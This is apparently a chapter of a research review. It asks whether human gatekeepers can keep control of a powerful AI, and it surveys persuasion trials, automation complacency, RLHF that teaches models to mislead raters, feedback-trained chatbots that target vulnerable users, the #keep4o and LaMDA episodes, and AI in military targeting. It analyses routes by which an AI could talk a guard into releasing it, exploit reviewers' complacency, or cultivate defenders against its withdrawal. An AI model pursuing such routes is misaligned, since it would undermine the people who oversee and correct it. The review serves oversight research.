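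The researchers estimate that an AI combining the best model, instructions and training would have a persuasive effect of about 16 percentage points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The models in the 2026 experiments were newer than GPT-4o and much more capable at most things, but their effect of about 13 pp was only slightly larger than GPT-4o's the year before. The comparison is loose because the issues and listeners differed. The small difference gives some support to Patel's doubt that skill at jobs such as coding brings skill at persuasion. It would also fit a ceiling on persuasion, or a limit on how much anyone can change a stranger's opinion in 14 minutes.

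### How long a change of mind lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the listeners from their first three experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people who rated the proposals again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is consistent with zero. In a separate follow-up, listeners from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

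In the 2025 trial, about 40% of the effect remained after one month. If it had kept shrinking at that rate, almost none would have been left after ten months, so part of a change of mind seems to fade within weeks while a small part lasts.

The fading wouldn't help if a guard released the AI immediately, because the AI would already be out by the time she changed her mind back. But the fading does strengthen the case for a compulsory delay before any release. A month's wait might remove more than half of the effect of a single conversation, provided the AI couldn't talk to her again in the meantime.

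### Eight weeks of hints

An AI that people use every day can try to persuade them over many conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a familiar assistant could change its users' minds without their noticing. They built a chatbot with the usual features and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

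The eight weeks of hints moved the share of people who would vote for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could easily be zero, and the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The other trials used a different measure. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, the open conversation moved people by about 12 points, close to the result in the 2026 experiments, and the hints moved them by about one. A more sensitive measure that combined three questions did show a small effect of the hints.

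The chatbot had few chances to bring up the payment. The researchers had picked a subject with links to jobs and money, but it came up in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never heard about it. The views of those who did hear about it shifted only a little more. A hint was usually about 50 words in a conversation about something else, while the open conversation contained about 200 words on the payment. Even so, users of the secretly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased and less keen to keep using it.

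This is reassuring for the public, since a company that wanted to steer its customers' politics would have to do it openly enough for someone to notice. But a gatekeeper can't avoid the subject, because her job is to discuss what the AI needs. In a side experiment closer to her position, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to take a favourable view of it. Opinions moved about five times as far as they did with the hints about basic income, and more than half of the change remained three weeks later.

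### Listeners who know what the speaker wants

A guard would also know that the machine might be trying to get out. If Mercier is right that people take a speaker's interests into account, this knowledge should protect her.

Showing people a chatbot's instructions can make it less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who received no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. Almost everyone had realised it was AI anyway, so the label gave them no new information. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim. They argued back more and found the chatbot colder and more manipulative.

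A general warning about chatbots may protect people from persuasion as well as one that reveals which side the chatbot will take. Orchinik and Rand (2026) report two experiments with 3,208 Americans in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They told some participants that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. This cut the change in participants' opinions by 48%, and revealing the chatbot's side made no clear further difference.

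Warnings reduced persuasion less when the AI argued against conspiracy theories. When Costello and colleagues told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, belief still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the warning, and the difference could be due to chance. The most likely reason is that the facts supported the AI's case. A warning gives people reason to discount a one-sided case for a policy, where they can assume there is another side, but it doesn't make good evidence weaker. Likewise, the engineer's model could disclose that getting the genetics database was one of its goals and still be right that the treatment required it.

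In all three studies, the experimenters gave the warning just before a short chat. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that people would get used to such notices. A guard who had read the same warning at the start of 200 shifts might well stop noticing it.

### From an opinion to a guarded decision

None of these trials tested whether a chatbot could persuade someone who had orders to refuse, had been warned about the speaker and would face consequences for giving in. The listeners were strangers paid a small fee. Most of them discussed policies they had never had to defend, for 15 minutes at most, and lost nothing by agreeing. A guard with a rule to follow should be harder to persuade. But the chatbots had only minutes to make their case and had nothing to offer in return.

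Strong conviction alone doesn't seem to stop people from changing their minds. The participants in Costello and colleagues' experiments were on average about 80% sure of their conspiracy theories. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had thought their theory more likely true than false thought it more likely false after the conversation, compared with 1.5% of the control group. The AI again had the better evidence, though, and nobody had ordered the participants to keep believing.

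It is also hard to say how many guards a 13-point shift would persuade. For illustration, suppose that guards' willingness to open the box follows a bell curve on the same 0 to 100 scale, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, and that a guard opens it once their willingness reaches 50. About one guard in 30,000 would open it without any persuasion. If a conversation raised every guard's willingness by 13 points, about one in 290 would, so an AI that could talk to hundreds of guards would have a good chance of finding one who would open the box. A warning that halved the shift would cut this to about one in 2,500, preventing almost nine in ten of the releases under these assumptions.

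## Experiments on how reliance on an adviser grows

The chatbots in these trials were trying to change people's minds, but the health ministry's committee stopped reading the bed lists without any persuasion, because the AI kept being right. Psychologists call this automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely after it has worked well for a while, and they were studying it in cockpits long before chatbots existed.

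### A machine that never changes

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand, while the computer monitored the instruments and corrected most faults. They were supposed to notice and respond to any fault the computer missed.

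*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of this kind with 24 people. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. In one group, the computer always caught 14 of the 16 faults for half of the people and always caught 9 for the other half. In the second group, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

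The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. After 40 minutes, people with the changeable machine were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with the constant machine caught only about a third. Whether the constant machine was good or poor made no detectable difference, so people stopped watching closely even when the machine missed seven faults every ten minutes. The researchers shut off the automatic monitoring for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group then noticed more faults, but still fewer than the other group.

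People in these experiments became complacent only when they were busy with other tasks. When watching the instruments was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the machine was. They also had little chance to learn from their lapses, because unnoticed faults corrected themselves after ten seconds. The ministry's committee is in much the same position, because it has plenty of other work and gets no signal when it misses something.

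Choosing better people may not help much. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. People also show automation bias, which means they follow a faulty decision aid or fail to act because it gave no warning. This affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions don't prevent it. The experiment with the changeable machine suggests that planting known errors would work better, because people would keep finding some. Airports do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans.

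Still, judging advice takes more than the attention needed to notice a needle on a dial. A committee member could read every line of a bed list and wrongly agree with it.

### How quickly reliance rises

In *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran six studies, each with three sessions, in which people estimated companies' credit ratings with help from an AI that was better at the task than they were. In each round, participants made a first estimate, saw the AI's estimate and could then revise their own. According to the researchers' summary in the Journal of Management Studies' *The Confidence Equation*, people at first treated the AI as a second opinion and changed their estimates only slightly. Over 30 rounds, as they saw how accurate it was, they gave its advice more weight but never deferred to it completely.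 Most final answers lay between the person's first estimate and the AI's.

This looks like sensible learning, and people who moved their estimates further towards the AI's made smaller errors. But their first estimates, made before they saw the advice, also drifted towards the AI's. That is a problem if the person is there to check the AI, because a reviewer who has learned the job from it may also have learned its mistakes, and will disagree with it less and less.

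Other experiments suggest that people start relying on a chatbot almost immediately. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI, for up to five minutes per question. In the first four conversations, the researchers controlled how often the AI argued for the right answer. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

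The first three experiments used GPT-4.5 and 671 American undergraduates. This table gives the share of people who switched to the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Participant's situation | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, learned the results | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, never learned the results | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, learned the results | 67% | 21% |
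| Confident and correct, never learned the results | 38% | 48% |

The researchers estimate that about 40% of people this unsure would have switched anyway, compared with only about 3% of the confident group. Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The 10-point difference in the last row could easily be due to chance.

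The third row is a small version of the treacherous turn. After participants had seen that the AI's first four answers were good, it argued against something they correctly believed with about 95% confidence. Two thirds of them gave in, compared with only 38% of people who never learned the results. So feedback protected people from an adviser that was always bad but made them more vulnerable to one that was good until the end. The ministry would be in the same position as the participants in the third row, because it would have checked the early bed lists and found them right.

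Errors reduced reliance, though less than one might expect. In the first experiment, when people received feedback and the AI was always wrong, 56% of those it disagreed with switched to its answer in the first conversation, and 35% did in the fourth. When the AI was right half the time, the share fell from 77% to 54%. Both declines come from small groups and include the effect of the arguments themselves. People who had seen the AI fail four times rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still followed it on the next question. Asking users whether they trust an AI is evidently a poor way to predict whether they will follow its advice.

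Participants were also bad at working out why the AI had failed. The researchers had instructed it to argue for the wrong answer, although it could have given the right one. Yet when it had been wrong every time, participants considered honest mistakes and deliberate deception about equally likely. Someone who mistakes deception for incompetence may ask the developer for a more capable version.

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using American adults recruited online, who all learned the results. In the first conversation, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer, compared with 50% for human advisers. By the fifth, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Past accuracy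 may have mattered more for the AI because people expect a machine to be more consistent than a person. The humans also gave poor explanations even when they were arguing for the right answer, so the feedback improved their reputation less.

People's trust in a system can depend on when they see its errors as well as how many they see. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), people reviewed the output of an image classifier. Its overall accuracy was the same for everyone, but some saw its errors at the beginning and others at the end. Experts who saw the errors early distrusted the system from then on, while experts who saw correct results first adjusted their trust as they went along. Novices relied on the system too much because they couldn't recognise its errors, and almost everybody would be a novice when judging a superintelligence's advice.

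Five conversations in one sitting are very different from years of use. Participants also earned nothing for a correct answer, and they would probably have thought longer if something had depended on it. The questions suited the AI, too. One was about how smooth a miniature Earth would be compared with a billiard ball, which few people have strong feelings about. People would probably defend a political opinion or a clinical judgement harder.

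### Following wrong advice when it matters

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot when bad advice seemed dangerous. A robot guided each of 26 people to a room, navigating badly on the way for half of them. The corridor then filled with artificial smoke, a fire alarm sounded, and the robot pointed the way out. All 26 followed it. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave by the door they had come in by. With only 26 people in the main experiment, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 11% by the rule of three, but it is remarkable that everyone followed the robot when half had just seen it fail. They had seconds to decide and may have assumed that an emergency robot knew something they didn't.

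In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had people play drone operators. The researchers first showed them pictures of civilian victims of such strikes so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then saw a rapid series of images, decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and later chose whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with each decision at random. When it disagreed, people usually changed their minds. Their first judgements were right about 70% of the time and their final ones about 50%, no better than chance.

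Doctors have far more knowledge to help them resist bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases and a chatbot's recommendations to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% and the others scored 85%, a gap that grew to 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors didn't affect scores on the three sound cases, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. The trial is small, and it is easier to accept a wrong recommendation for a written case than for a patient who is getting worse.

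*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer that people are prone to give even without advice. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the correct answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation.

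In the first experiment, 121 of the 359 people had no chatbot, and they got 46% of the puzzles right. The others got 71% right when their chatbot was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny.

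The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of these people would have chosen the wrong answer without help. A fairer estimate starts from the 14-point fall in accuracy across all the puzzles. If the chatbot affected accuracy only when people consulted it, which they did in about 53% of cases, it lowered accuracy in those cases by roughly 27 points. That is still a serious loss on puzzles that anyone could check with pencil and paper.

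Access to the chatbot also made people more confident (77%, against 65% for people without it), though about half its answers were wrong. People who had received more wrong answers were not detectably less confident. In a second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit made everyone less accurate but not noticeably more inclined to follow bad advice. A third experiment added payments for correct answers and feedback after each puzzle, which improved performance, but a faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy.

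The chatbot was GPT-4o, which is long out of date, but the researchers chose its answers in advance, so a newer model would have given the same ones. A better model might have defended them more skilfully. People who enjoy effortful thinking did better when the chatbot was wrong, and those who trusted AI did worse. Jones and colleagues similarly found that people who like to think things through were harder to persuade, but people who said they knew the subject were no harder to persuade. An organisation that wants reviewers who are hard to persuade may therefore do better to choose people who like to think things through than to choose people for their expertise.

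### When people abandon the machine

There is also plenty of evidence that people trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and to bet on either their own judgement or a statistical model. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They had also seen it make mistakes, which they forgave less readily than a person's.

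Later work also finds that visible errors reduce trust. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, report that trust in an algorithm drops quickly when people see it make a mistake, especially on a task they consider easy. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), advisers made mistakes with or without an AI assistant to correct them. Whether people had seen the adviser err affected their trust more than how the AI stepped in.

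These results seem to contradict the evacuation experiment, where people followed a robot they had just watched blunder, but the situations differed. Dietvorst's participants saw each forecast beside the true outcome, and no model can forecast a student's career exactly, so they saw one error after another. They also had an obvious alternative, their own judgement, and time to choose it. The people evacuating through smoke had little time and no better plan. The people flying the simulated aircraft were busy, and any failure they missed disappeared without their being told about it.

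People therefore seem to stop relying on a machine when they can see its errors, recognise them as errors and do the job some other way. They seem to become complacent when any of these conditions is missing. This interpretation draws on experiments that differ in many other ways, and no single study has varied all three conditions. But it fits the table from Jones and colleagues, in which a bad record lowered reliance only if somebody told people about it.

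A brilliant adviser would make few errors, and people would recognise even fewer. Suppose the ministry's AI gives bad advice 2% of the time, and the committee reads one recommendation in ten and recognises half the bad ones it reads. Each recommendation then has a one in a thousand chance of being bad and being recognised as bad. Over 200 recommendations, the AI would probably make about four errors, but there is an 82% chance that the committee would recognise none. If the committee read everything and recognised every error, the chance of finding none would be below 2%.

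Algorithm aversion might still protect people if a single conspicuous failure put them off an adviser and that failure were recoverable, such as a bad bed list. But a strategic adviser has strong reason to avoid small visible errors, and a good record doesn't reveal its aims, so the first failure anyone notices could be irreversible. An adviser that can talk may also have more influence after its mistakes than a statistical model would. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the results were about equally ready to abandon an AI that argued its case and one that only announced an answer, but the AI that argued was much more persuasive to begin with. After four errors, it still persuaded 21% of people who were confident and right, compared with 6% for the AI that only announced an answer.

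Everett and colleagues describe a study across several cultures in which people said they trusted AI advice on moral questions less than human advice, but changed their judgements about as much in response to AI advice as to human advice. People who tell pollsters they distrust AI may therefore still follow its advice.

### Answers trained to win approval

Some of this misplaced trust may come from how developers train chatbots. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers that would get higher ratings. This works well if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, but if they can't, the training rewards wrong answers that look right as much as correct ones.

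Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the model is right half the time. Raters then approve 65% of its answers. If training makes the model right 60% of the time, approval rises to 70%. If training leaves its accuracy unchanged but makes its wrong answers so plausible that raters approve 64% of them, approval rises to 77%. Training can therefore push a model toward deception even if nobody wants a deceptive model.

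*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports this effect. Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models on questions about long texts and on programming tasks, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The models belong to an earlier generation, and judges with more time would have caught more errors, though a chair who signs the bed list between two meetings doesn't have even ten minutes.

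Training on approval can also teach a model whom to mislead. Williams and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, a few of whom were easy to manipulate. The chatbots learned to pick out and mislead those users, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who tested such a chatbot on a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem. Real users are less predictable than simulated ones, so the study is better evidence that such training can produce this behaviour than that it commonly does.

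Explanations, which people often recommend as a safeguard, can make people follow an AI more even when it is wrong. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict such things as whether a student would pass a course. An AI gave them its own prediction, with or without a written explanation. Neutral explanations led people to follow the AI more often, but the increase was at least as large when it was wrong as when it was right. People were therefore no more accurate overall, even though they learned after every answer whether they had been correct. Heavily persuasive explanations added nothing further and slowed people down.

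Developers have reduced flattery, one obvious symptom of training on approval. Jones and colleagues found that, in comparable conversations, GPT-4.5 flattered people 40% of the time and GPT-5 only 8%. This is probably an improvement, because AIs that flattered people in their opening message tended to be more successful at persuading them. But when the researchers told the models to argue for a wrong answer, GPT-5 used misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. Human coders often disagreed about which statements were misleading, which makes the comparison uncertain and suggests that the habit would be hard to train away.

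In mathematics and much of programming, a developer can have a computer check the AI's answers instead of relying on human approval. No program can check advice on how a ministry should run its hospitals, so the developer may have to use customers' reactions. If the developer trained the next version of the AI on the ministry's decisions, every list the chair had signed without reading would count as good.

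## What people have done with deployed AI systems

Hundreds of millions of people have used AI for months or years for their own purposes, whereas participants in an experiment usually go home within an hour or two. Some users become attached to a system and protest when its developer withdraws it. Some defer to it on questions they would otherwise have decided themselves. Others delegate tasks to it without approving each step. People who do one of these things don't always do the others. A programmer may let an AI agent edit a thousand files without becoming attached to it, and someone who chats with an AI every evening may never take its advice.

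### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and it did so on 13 February. Wu (2026), who gives these dates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, adds that OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to switch and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

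Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, written in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, about ten posts each. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the accounts equal about one user in 128,000. Many supporters surely never posted under the hashtag, but those who did were a small, persistent minority. Posting was heaviest around the February retirement, which OpenAI went ahead with anyway, so the campaign's size doesn't explain why the company gave way the first time.

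About 23,000 of the posts gave a reason for keeping the model, and a post could count under two reasons. Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship came up in 37%, and the way GPT-4o wrote in 31%. Another 29% appealed to users' rights, and 28% complained that nothing else could adequately replace the model. A smaller study of 1,482 posts, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), found signs of a personal attachment in 27%. Other people were annoyed that a tool they used for work had vanished without notice. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and compared the old model to a friend.

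Customers say much of this when a company discontinues any product they like, and these users may well have been right that the new model suited them less. But the campaign matters for human control because withdrawing a model is one way a company exercises that control. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

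As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o had no plan to win defenders. But a chatbot trained partly on users' approval may please people enough to gain defenders without having any aims of its own. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. We can't tell from users' posts defending GPT-4o alone whether it meant to win them over, because an AI that cultivated its users on purpose would have prompted much the same posts. A more informative test would be whether a model tries harder to charm people who could protect it, such as journalists or its developer's staff, than everyone else.

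OpenAI kept its ability to act throughout the protest. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. One member of its technical staff wrote publicly that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. Still, the protest helped keep the model available for about six months after its first removal. The delay did not matter much because GPT-4o's main fault was being too agreeable. If a developer withdrew a model because it was dangerous, it would have to convince attached users of the danger, and some of them might trust the model more than the company. In the posts Wu analyzed, the most common theme was how OpenAI had responded and whether people could trust it.

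### The engineer who spoke up for LaMDA

Three years earlier, Google engineer Blake Lemoine had become a defender of LaMDA, a chatbot the company had built but not yet released to the public. His job was to test whether it would produce discriminatory language. Over months of conversation, he came to believe that it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. In one exchange, LaMDA's output described a very deep fear of being turned off.

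Managers at Google examined Lemoine's evidence and rejected it. He then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and contacted a congressional office. In June 2022, he told his story to The Washington Post and published a transcript. Google put him on leave and dismissed him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules. The company said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims.

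Lemoine was closer to a gatekeeper than the GPT-4o users were, because his employer paid him to look for faults in the system. He also had professional experience with chatbots and knew how they worked. He had no power to release LaMDA, so nobody can say whether he would have, but he broke rules on its behalf and lost his job over it. LaMDA had learned from text written by people, including many stories about machines that fear being switched off, so it could produce a sentence expressing that fear without any plan to recruit him.

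One case among hundreds of testers is reassuring if a release needs everyone's agreement, but worrying if any tester can release the system alone. We can't estimate a rate from it, because others may have been moved and kept quiet. Even if Lemoine had been right that LaMDA was sentient, that would not have been enough reason to release it. Its feelings would have been a reason to treat it well, but not evidence that it was trustworthy, just as some people belong in prison even though they are sentient.

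### Handing judgement to a chatbot

The two cases above involve people who spoke up. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks at ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. Claude read the conversations so that nobody had to look at private messages. A small version of the model filtered out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a larger version rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

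The researchers looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential". In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user might trust only Claude's opinion of right and wrong.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, involving false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, a figure the researchers consider conservative for a large chatbot, that would be about 76,000 a day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

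Some users asked Claude to write messages to a romantic partner word for word, and kept coming back for the next one over 50 or 100 exchanges. Claude included the emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending. Others called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. A few users later regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me". Clear signs that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048% of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because people don't always return to tell a chatbot what happened.

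The severe rate of 0.076% could be too high. In tests against human raters, over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human's on a four-level scale, so it could still have rated some moderate cases as severe. If it wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. The rate could also be too low, because the filter missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases in its own test.

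Claude seldom started these problems. In the most common pattern, the user voiced a suspicion or a flattering idea about themselves, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user came back with a bigger version. This fits Mercier's view that persuasion mostly works when it pushes people where they already want to go. It is poor evidence that an AI could talk an unwilling guard into opening a door, but it is more relevant to the engineer with the sick brother, who is already partly willing.

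Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more thumbs-up ratings than average. This is a warning for developers who train on such ratings, though Sharma and colleagues point out that the ratings may also reflect a real wish to defer. Deferring can be sensible, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why, because Claude had changed in that time, and the people who sent feedback, or how much they trusted AI, may have changed too. The researchers also studied each conversation separately, so they couldn't track how one person's use of AI changed over time.

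People may also encounter persuasion when they expect only information. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) turned Reddit posts into opening questions and simulated 6,000 conversations, with AI models playing both the user and the adviser. When the advisers weren't told to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies still contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63% of 372 popular human replies to the same posts.

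The most common technique was the appeal to logic, which appeared in 69% of the AI replies and 23% of the human ones, so the figure for AI is less alarming than it sounds. By this definition, a doctor who explains why a patient should take a pill is using persuasion, and a longer reply has more room for techniques of every kind. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that the presence of a technique doesn't mean it works, and no real user read these replies. A more useful finding is that when the researchers did tell the models to persuade, prompts for the user to stop and reflect fell by about 18 percentage points, to 4% of replies. If real systems behave the same way, a drop like that might reveal that an AI adviser had started trying to persuade its user.

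Surveys can cover people whose conversations researchers can't read. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. These figures don't measure how often this happened or how serious the consequences could have been, and some output, such as an invitation to an office party, doesn't need fact-checking. But people who don't check their work also miss some of their mistakes, so the share who made mistakes because of AI may be higher than 56%.

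### Letting agents act without approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can edit files and run commands, but it asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the setting. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to figures Anthropic published in February 2026 and reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share was over 40% by the time users had completed about 750 sessions.

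In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reprinted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic described users' shift towards giving the agent more independence as a steady accumulation of trust. It added that some users may have wanted this all along and been slow to change the default. The agent's longest uninterrupted turns, about one in a thousand, also grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, although a typical turn still took about 45 seconds.

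This looks like the health ministry's slide from reading every bed list to reading one in ten, but the same figures could appear even if nobody became less careful. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 of them approve everything automatically from the first day. Those 20 stay, while 50 of the 80 careful users get tired of the constant requests and stop using the agent. Of the 50 who remain, 40% approve everything automatically, up from 20%, though nobody has changed their behavior. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic could follow the same people over time, or change the default for a random half of new users and see how many change it back.

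Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. This is a good reason to doubt the claim that they have stopped supervising. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* likewise describes people who let the agent work and step in when something looks unusual. Someone who approves 200 harmless actions one by one may be paying less attention than someone who lets the agent run and watches for trouble, because pressing "yes" can become a habit. The people in the simulated aircraft stopped noticing faults in a similar way.

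Still, the two styles of supervision offer different protection. People approve an action before it happens, but they usually interrupt one after it has begun, which may be too late if the agent is deleting a database. They can also interrupt only when they notice something wrong. Today's agents make visible mistakes, so programmers get regular practice at catching them. They would get less practice with a far more capable agent, and an agent trying to hide an action would make it look normal. The 9% is therefore evidence of how people handle a fallible agent, but very little evidence of how they would handle a deceptive one.

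### Advice in governments and armed forces

Members of the British House of Commons also appear to use AI to help write speeches, according to Sharma and colleagues. A speech has little effect until other people vote, and they can argue with it first. Armed forces use AI for decisions that leave much less time for argument.

The US military's main system of this kind is Palantir's Maven Smart System. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Arms Control Association describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identifies which unit is best placed to hit a target, and proposes routes of attack and weapons. The Pentagon made Maven an official long-term programme in March 2026, and Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian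 Stop Rule* (2026).

Reports differ on what Anthropic's Claude did inside this system. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a report that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Officers in a hurry may make little distinction between a point of interest and a target.

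### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). US databases still listed the compound as a site of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show walls between the school and the neighbouring base by about 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

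Torpey's account of the causes comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg about an unreleased Pentagon review. They blamed bad intelligence, old images and too much reliance on Maven. They said some users expected the software to flag outdated records or contradictions, although it is unclear why. Maven listed the compound among its recommended targets for the first day. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

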